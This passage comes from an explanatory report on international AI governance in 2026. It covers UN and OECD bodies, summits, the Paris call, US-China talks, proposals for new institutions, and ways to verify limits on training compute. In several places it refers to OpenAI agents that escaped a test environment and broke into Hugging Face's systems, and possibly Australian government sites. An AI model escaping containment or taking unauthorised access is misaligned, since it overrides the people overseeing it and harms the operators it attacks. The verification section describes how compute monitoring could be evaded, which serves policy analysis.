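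Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so any agreement between the panel and the International AI Safety Report is only partly independent. Both publish too rarely to warn of particular dangers. The panel's preliminary report, for example, came out eight days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face.

The panel's work feeds into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners were to discuss how to regulate a technology that changes faster than its rules (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)). Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. Under the General Assembly's resolution, each Dialogue ends with a summary by the co-chairs, which is not binding. The Dialogue's main advantage is that it includes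 small countries, which other talks on frontier AI often leave out.

### Testing together

Public testing institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with the European Commission in November 2024. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

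The network has run three joint tests. The first, in 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to make things up. In the second, which covered ten languages, models' safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. The third, in 2025, tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking ability.

The main aim each time was to compare methods. This is useful because results depend heavily on how testers run a test. If institutes in Tokyo and London run the same test in the same way, a third country can rely on the result without repeating it. But the network has no right to access anyone's models, and governments can interfere with its members' work, as the Trump administration did when it blocked foreign testers.

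### What developers report

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, during Japan's presidency. The code grew out of talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a framework for reporting on the code. Companies fill in a questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. About 20 organisations had published answers by spring 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

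The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. They describe a company's general practices, so officials would not learn of an escaped agent from them. The OECD has also proposed a common format for incident reports, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The format would let governments compare incidents across borders, but it does not oblige companies to report them.

### Binding law

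The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has written the first treaty on states' duties regarding AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. A state that signs is not bound until it ratifies the treaty. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. It did not have enough ratifications by the start of 2026.

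Each party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also address the risks that other companies create, but it can choose between applying the treaty's duties to them and taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice. A frontier developer's obligations would therefore depend on its own government's decision, even if every signatory ratified the treaty.

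The treaty also excludes national defence, and lets states exempt activities that protect national security. It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Australian Medicare case might fall under that exception if California's allegations are true, because privacy is a human right. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to fit under it. The parties are to meet and review one another's reports, but no international court enforces the treaty.

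### From Bletchley to Delhi

The AI summits first focused on severe risks and later shifted towards economic opportunity. At Bletchley in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that named the dangers of frontier models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris an "AI Action Summit", and the columnist Parmy Olson complained in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* that its final statement had more about economic opportunity than about safety. China and India were among its 61 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. India's "AI Impact Summit" in Delhi in February 2026 dealt mainly with access to AI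 and its use in development. Its voluntary declaration placed fewer demands on developers than earlier ones and drew wider support, with endorsements from more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China.

### The Paris call of November 2026

The summer's incidents renewed leaders' attention to severe risks. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 participants in person and online, and the meeting ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security. Six governments, ten companies and four research and campaign organisations signed it. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral,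 OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) has the fullest account of the promises. The signatories will build a common framework for evaluating models, drawing on the testing institutes' network. It will focus on hacking, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public database. They also promised better early warnings of serious incidents and will study whether to create a new mechanism for cooperating on them.

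Developers agreed to disclose what their models can do and the known risks, help qualified outsiders evaluate the models, have a way to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments agreed to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had already accepted much of this by signing the EU's code of practice, which covers outside testing and incident reports. The shared database could add more, because a detailed enough common format would let outsiders compare developers' results for the first time. The promise on liability could also matter to people harmed by a model from another country, but each government would still have to change its law.

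BetaKit reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, as did the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, whose governments also did not sign. *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Arab 48, 2026) lists no official EU representative among the participants. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, so the six governments that signed have at most a tenth of that computing power. The signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft partly make up for this, because these companies made commitments that the US government did not.

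The French communiqué sets no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain intends to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so it may be a better place to seek their support. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that countries could oversee models in different ways.

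### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. On 25 September, at the end of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced that the two governments would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

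The official American and Chinese accounts of the talks, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ little in substance. The next exchange is scheduled "by November 2026" in the American account and "in November" in the Chinese one. The Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese call them the "AI Dialogue", although the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports.

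Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's foreign ministry wrote that both countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how much human involvement would be enough. President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons.

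It is unclear whether the US-China AI dialogue due in November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, still described it as due that month. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that Bessent had expected the talks to cover how each country tests advanced models before release.

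As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need laws or rules requiring large developers to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree which incidents to pass on, and probably hire technical staff. He expects one trigger for an alert to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country.

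The July attack shows why domestic reporting has to come first. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital's network instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have asked Washington within hours whether the attack was deliberate. American officials could not have given a reliable answer, because OpenAI did not yet know, and no federal statute written for frontier AI would have required the company to tell them once it found out. A channel between the two governments would still have let the Americans say that they had ordered no attack and were investigating, which could help in a crisis if Beijing believed them.

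### China's world AI organisation

China has also founded an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, with headquarters in the city (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). China had proposed it a year earlier. The founders include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia and ten African countries (Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026)). Xi presented it as an answer to the needs of the Global South, the world's poorer countries. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023 (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

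The agreement commits the organisation to promoting cooperation and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China's state news agency reported these aims in some detail but mentioned no budget and no power to inspect a model or set binding limits. The organisation could still matter for frontier safety if China used it to share tests with countries that cannot design their own. It would do little to restrain the leading American developers, because the United States is not a founder.

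### What nobody does

The EU's AI Office can make developers open their records for models on the European market, but no other international body can. The testing institutes can ask for access, and the UN panel works mainly from existing research. A government outside the EU that doubts a foreign developer's test results therefore has to persuade the developer, or the developer's own government, to let someone check them.

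No one is responsible for investigating AI incidents that cross borders. When an airliner crashes abroad, an international convention determines which country leads the investigation and allows the country that built the aircraft to take part, but AI has no equivalent. If OpenAI's models did enter Australian government websites, the damage was in Australia while the logs were in the United States, and Australian investigators had no special right to see them.

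No official body checks whether companies keep the promises they make at summits. Four signatories of the Seoul commitments weakened their pledges to pause without having to justify the change to the governments that had obtained them. The Paris call also lacks such a check so far.

There is also no common limit on what a frontier model may do, and nobody has the authority to set one. The network of testing institutes could help test models against such a limit, but it does not include China. The United States and China can discuss frontier tests directly only in their bilateral dialogue, which includes no other country.

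## What new international institution has been proposed?

Proposals for a new international institution range from a panel that summarises research to a treaty that would halt the most advanced AI development. In early December 2026, Canada was promoting a Technology Stability Board but had not confirmed that the board would be created.

### What the institutions would do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on the risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set international standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they comply. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy powerful AI and give poorer countries access to it, much as the partnership Gavi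 buys vaccines for them. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and access to companies' models they need for safety research.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel already do much of the work proposed for the commission. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the collaborative could spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones, and that the safety project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them. Other proposals develop the idea of a governance organisation, but they differ on whom it should check and what should happen to those who fail.

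An inspectorate would check developers or data centres directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the researcher Haydn Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), alongside an agreement on chips modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and its inspectors check that none has been diverted to weapons. If a country breaks its agreement, the agency's Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. However, the five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. If an AI agency exempted the United States and China in the same way, it would miss nearly all the leading developers.

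*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. The organisation would set minimum standards for how a country oversees its developers and audit that oversight. Members would refuse to import goods that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

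Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards and audits national authorities, but only governments can keep a foreign airline out. From May 2021 to September 2023, the American regulator barred Mexican airlines from adding American routes because it had found that Mexico's regulator fell short of the standards. The ban covered safe airlines too, so every Mexican airline had a reason to press its government for better oversight. A similar ban would be harder to apply to AI, because a customs officer cannot tell which goods a foreign model helped to design. The proposed scheme also leaves out military AI.

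One proposal is a joint laboratory where countries would do AI research together. European countries founded the physics laboratory CERN in 1954, partly because none of them could afford large accelerators alone. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the boldest AI version, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. That would end the race between companies if every country enforced the monopoly. Unlike CERN, which publishes its results, an AI laboratory would have to guard its model weights, including from its own members' spies. Urenco, a uranium enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands formed in the early 1970s, is a precedent for this security risk. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors, copied centrifuge designs and used them in Pakistan's nuclear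 weapons programme.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders think superintelligence would probably kill everyone if anyone built it soon, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitored smaller ones. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, though people could keep using existing models. The restrictions would last until development could safely continue. Members could use sanctions and, in extreme cases, force against a country that refused to stop. They would give up a great deal of useful technology, so the case for the treaty depends on the danger being severe and near.

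### How Canada's board would work

Canada's model is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the world's financial system. The G20 created it in April 2009, less than seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. It replaced a forum that the G7 had founded in 1999, and in 2013 it became a non-profit association under Swiss law (FSB, 2018). It is not based on a treaty, and it has a staff of about 40. Its members include the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions (FSB, 2026).

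The members agree on a policy and each puts it into effect at home. The board's decisions are not legally binding, so it relies on "moral suasion and peer pressure", as the FSB puts it. Members also agree to let the others review them. The *Financial Stability Board Handbook for Peer Reviews* describes some reviews that compare how all the members have carried out one policy, and others that examine a single country's rules and whether it has acted on earlier recommendations. Under its charter, the FSB also supports planning for cross-border crises and runs early-warning exercises with the International Monetary Fund.

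Every year the Financial Stability Board (FSB) names the banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. But nobody can force a slow member to act. Banking regulators agreed on the last part of the Basel III rules on bank capital in 2017, and the United States had not adopted it by the end of 2025.

In mid-September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it would make sense to create an AI safety board similar to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with other G7 ministers on 22 September. Solomon said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

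Testing models would make the new board quite different from the FSB, which leaves bank examinations to national regulators. A staff of forty can organise peer reviews, but testing would probably take more people. Britain's AI Security Institute alone had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The board would need either its own testers, with a right of access to models, or national institutes that did the testing and let the board compare their results. Solomon's remarks are consistent with either arrangement.

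Carney has since described a more modest minimum, telling a summit in Shenzhen on 18 November that countries should develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*. He had met Xi Jinping the day before, but the Canadian account of their talks names no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Solomon said on 3 December that countries needed to set something up "very quickly", Global News (2026) reported. When reporters asked whether the board would definitely go ahead, he replied, "We're working with our allies."

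In April 2026, the FSB itself began gathering information from its members about a frontier model, Anthropic's Mythos, to share with regulators and central banks, according to Business Standard's *Financial Stability Board to share insights on Anthropic's Mythos*. Officials worried that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model. The FSB could share what its members knew, but it had no power to get them access.

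### Are there national regulators to do the work?

A stability board depends on members that have authority in their own countries. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal essay by a former chief of staff at the OECD, argues that the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, works because its members are officials with roughly the same mandate. AI has no equivalent group of officials, since few countries have an AI ministry and, according to the essay, those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies.

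Some national regulators already have power over AI models. The EU's AI Office can demand records, evaluate a model and restrict its sale, and China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot off the market. But British and American institutes test closed models only with the developer's consent. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that neither CAISI, the American testing institute, nor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has a mandate to require reports of AI incidents or enforce rules about them. American officials would therefore join the proposed board with some of the weakest powers, although their country has the most frontier developers. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and governs the Bank of England, told the G20 in August that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber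 risk is top concern for global financial stability*.

Banking regulators also have common measures, such as a bank's capital relative to its risky assets. Mehta proposes an equivalent for AI:

effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely deployed model. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP that scores 0.5 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach has 5 × 10^24 FLOP at risk. Officials could add up these figures across companies to see risk building up in the industry, which reviews of single models can miss.

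One weakness of the formula is that it gives a model sealed in a test environment a very low reach score, even though the model could escape, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Mehta would therefore set a small minimum reach score for very capable models. The size of that minimum is a matter of judgement, and countries with frontier developers would have an interest in keeping it low.

Bailey would begin with testing. He wrote in September that formal regulation may well emerge over time, but that it is not "the right place to start" (The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026)). A stability board could follow that order. Members need only a competent testing institute to compare methods and discuss incidents, so the board could begin before they had passed any new laws. However, it could not expect members to stop a dangerous model until they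 had passed those laws.

### One dangerous model, three institutions

Suppose Britain and its partners have agreed that a model crosses a danger threshold if it can break into well-defended networks without human help, and a company in Britain then trains such a model.

Under a stability board, British officials would learn of the ability if the company told them or had let the AI Security Institute test the model. They would pass the finding to the board's other members, who could warn their hospitals and banks and check their own developers' models. The board could recommend that Britain hold the model back, but the British government would decide, and as of December 2026 it had no power designed to enforce such a decision. The EU might be able to keep the model off its own market, but the company could keep using it in Britain.

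An inspectorate could learn of the model from the company's declarations or from its own tests, without relying on British officials. Its governing board would decide whether Britain had broken the agreement. If Britain refused to stop the company and the treaty followed the IAEA's procedure, the case would go to the Security Council, where Britain, the United States and China each have a veto. Britain could then block sanctions whatever the inspectors had found. Referral can also fail when the country concerned has no veto. After North Korea refused an inspection, the IAEA reported it to the Council in 1993, but the country went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006.

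A certification body might not hear about this model, because it audits the national regulator. It would check whether Britain requires developers to test for the ability, report it and stop. If Britain did not, the body could withdraw its certificate, and other members could restrict British AI products and stop selling chips to Britain. The model might have been on sale for months by then, but the threat of losing trade could have persuaded Britain to pass a suitable law years earlier.

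| | Who learns of it | Who decides | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability board | National testers, then other members | The British government | Britain, if it has the power; others in their own markets |
| Inspectorate | International inspectors | The agency's governing board | Britain; the Security Council, subject to vetoes |
| Certification | The British regulator, if the law requires reports | The regulator; the certifying body judges its work later | The regulator; other members, through trade |

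Under MIRI's treaty, the company would already have broken the rules by training the model, provided it used more than 10^24 FLOP.

A new institution could limit vetoes. According to IPS Journal, the OECD's anti-bribery body approves its assessment of a country even if one member objects, so the country under review cannot block the report. A stability board could adopt the same rule without a treaty. The rule would make criticism harder to suppress, though a government could still ignore that criticism.

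### Membership, speed and secrecy

A small group can usually agree faster, and few countries have frontier developers. But a G7 board would leave out China, which is a member of the Financial Stability Board. It would also make decisions for countries that have no seat, even though escaped agents could attack their hospitals too.

A certification scheme needs many members because it penalizes outsiders by cutting off their trade with members. Suppose a hypothetical country earns $50 billion a year from AI exports and would have to spend $10 billion a year to meet the standards. If members buy 10 percent of its exports, refusing to comply loses it $5 billion, so it is better off refusing. If they buy 30 percent, it would lose $15 billion and is better off complying. The scheme would therefore put the least pressure on outsiders at the start, unless its first members included a market as large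 as the EU or the United States.

Giving an institution legal force often takes time. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA's statute took effect in July 1957. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls to a third each year, as in the earlier example, it would fall to about a fiftieth in that time, but only by about half in the seven months it took to create the FSB. The comparison favors the FSB, because it took over from a working forum.

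Governments have sometimes created new bodies quickly after a shock. IPS Journal mentions the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in November 1974, 13 months after Arab producers began an embargo. Its members accepted a binding duty to hold emergency oil stocks. Mehta would start with a voluntary reporting pilot and turn it into law later. The pilot would provide early experience, but companies and governments comfortable with a voluntary scheme may never agree to make it law.

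Any institution that shares safety knowledge could also spread dangerous abilities. In the British example, other countries would want the test that revealed the model's hacking skill, to run on their own models. But a detailed account of how the model broke in would also help an attacker, and a copy of the weights would give another government the same ability. A similar problem arose with nuclear technology when Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful use, and India used plutonium from it in the nuclear device it tested in 1974.

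The institution could share test methods and overall scores while the developer kept the model's weights. Foreign testers could examine the model on the developer's computers under supervision. Countries without frontier developers would get warnings but not the technology, and some may want more in return for joining.

### The politics since September

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) proposes that UN members explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries when a model crosses a capability threshold. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the joint statement on 21 September 2026, and its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They also want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent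 evaluators enough access, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents.

The statement does not create an agency or specify the thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The organisers chose not to ask for a pause in development. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers a UN body of that kind but left the form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Støre thinks the G7 and G20 could hold more focused discussions on the matter.

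In a speech at the UN the next day, Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Three days later the White House announced an AI incident channel with China, so he does not oppose every international arrangement. He seems to object to a body that could judge American companies. Canada was also cautious. When a reporter asked Solomon whether Canada was taking a leading role in setting up the board, he pointed to domestic legislation.

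The EU renewed its push for a global AI pact in November, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that the EU hopes a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make a deal more likely. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees an opportunity to work with Congress but expects it to take time. Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială* reports that Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, supports Britain's plan to make AI a priority of its G20 presidency and wants more international testing, with access to the latest American models.

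Congress can do more for a stability board than for a treaty. The president negotiates treaties, and approving one takes two-thirds of the Senate, well above the Democrats' new majority. Without any foreign agreement, Congress could give an American agency the power to test models and require incident reports. Trump could veto such a law, but if it took effect, the United States would have the kind of regulator that a stability board needs.

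### Do institutions create cooperation?

Sceptics think an institution's design matters much less than what powerful countries want. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own. A 2021 OECD agreement offers some support. It set a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent and unravelled after Trump withdrew the United States, according to IPS Journal. In the sceptics' view, an American government determined to stay ahead of China would ignore a stability board, and if it wanted limits, it could agree on them with China directly.

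Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that countries with a common interest can still fail to cooperate, because each fears that the others will cheat. He argued that an institution can reduce that fear by showing each country what the others are doing.

A simple game shows when this helps. Two countries each decide whether to restrain their developers or let them race. The table gives invented payoffs for one country.

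| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks the other will restrain its developers with probability p, restraint is the better choice when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which means p must be above two-thirds. If an institution raised each country's confidence in the other from a half to three-quarters, both would switch from racing to restraint.

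But suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains a lasting lead. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does, and better information doesn't change that. A penalty such as the loss of trade could, but only if other powerful countries were willing to impose it.

Nobody knows which set of payoffs is closer to how Washington and Beijing see AI. Trump's speeches suggest the second set. The incident channel suggests that both governments see some shared danger, though sharing warnings is a much smaller commitment than restraining their companies. The oil importers of 1974 already wanted protection from another embargo, and the International Energy Agency helped them organise it. Canada's board could similarly help governments that already fear escaped agents, but it would have little effect on a government that cares more about winning the race.

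## Could limits agreed between states be verified?

A country that restrains its AI developers wants to know that its rivals are restraining theirs. Most proposals for checking this focus on computing hardware, because a spy can't copy an advanced chip the way they could copy a model's weights or a training method. Chips also have serial numbers, and very few companies can make the best ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Training a frontier model also takes so many chips that developers normally house them in large buildings that use a lot of power.

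### How visible is a frontier training run?

Suppose two countries agree to declare every training run of 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and the run lasts 90 days (about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds), the developer needs

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 10 megawatts (MW), so 32,000 would draw about 32 MW, as much as 25,000 American homes. They report that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 MW, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Infrared cameras could also detect the heat, and the electricity company would know about the connection.

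Outsiders would still not know what the chips were doing, because climate simulations also use a lot of power for long periods. A patient developer could stay at the edge of what satellites reliably find by using 10,000 chips for about 290 days. A lower limit would be much harder to check from outside. MIRI's draft treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size takes only 320 chips for 90 days and about 0.3 MW, so it could be done in an ordinary commercial building.

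### Counting the chips

Satellites can therefore find large sites, but a government needs other methods to learn how many chips are inside and what they compute. The readiness ratings below come mainly from Ansari, who assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Needs engineering but no new research | A company's computing capacity |
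| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering but no new research | Sites that armed forces want to hide |
| Data centre reports | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now | Customers and the size of their projects |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present and working | Usable now | Layout and equipment |
| Meter built into the chip | How many operations it performed | Perhaps 5½ to 8 years away | Anything on the chip, if it has a hidden function |
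| Cryptographic evidence | Whether a declared run obeyed the rules | Research stage | Very little, if it works |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Possibly any violation | Usable now, with uncertain results | Anything an informant knows |

A registry would follow each chip from the factory until its owner scraps it. Its main weakness is the chips sold before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and that 15.7 million of them can be traced to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need less than 1 percent of those 4.5 million chips.

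To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded question and times the answer. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than five milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 750 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as highly effective, although it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

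Cloud companies could start reporting large users now, because they already record chip use for billing. But a customer could split a training run among several companies so that no single report looked suspicious. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use. Ansari cites 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work.

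Inspectors can check a report by visiting the site, but they can be fooled too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers replaced machines that had already gone to China, and one of the men posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors confirm that the equipment works. They also suggest a cheaper check: the authorities ask an owner at short notice to send back a few chips chosen at random. An owner who had smuggled those chips abroad would struggle to produce them.

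### Checking what the chips compute

A meter inside the chip could count its operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they were designed for finding faults, not for stopping an owner from falsifying the readings. Ansari cites estimates that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out a political problem with built-in meters. A government cannot be sure that a foreign chip has no secret function, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. China already has this worry, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20 chip, though Nvidia denied building any.

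According to the report, separate devices on a data centre's network cables or power supply are more promising. Manufacturers could perhaps make these within months, using older technology that both countries can inspect. Such devices are still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for one that records a cluster's network traffic, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from a single type of Nvidia chip. The devices can also leak secrets, because very detailed power readings can reveal data from the model. Readings averaged over many chips are much safer.

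Cryptography could limit how much the developer reveals. At intervals during training, the developer would save a copy of the model, compute a short code from it and the training data, and give the other country only the code. The code would not reveal the files, but it would no longer match if the developer changed them. Later, the developer would take the files to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded. Computers there would check the files against the codes, repeat a sample of the training steps and run any agreed tests. The other country would learn only the result, such as whether the run had stayed below the limit.

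No such system yet works at frontier scale, and Ansari notes that the methods for proving how a developer trained a model are not yet provably secure. A developer could also provide perfect evidence about one training run while hiding another. The two countries would therefore still need to account for every large group of chips.

People may notice violations that the devices miss. A secret run on 32,000 chips would probably involve engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might talk. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work the quickest methods to set up. They cannot say how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Informants might also reveal trade secrets, so the paper proposes that they report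 privately and only on narrow subjects. Intelligence agencies may be unwilling to show their evidence to other countries, which would then have to take the accusation on trust.

Harack and colleagues conclude that countries cannot yet verify compliance with detailed rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but warn that someone could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done. Miles Brundage worked on both reports, so they are not fully independent.

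### Smaller runs, scattered chips

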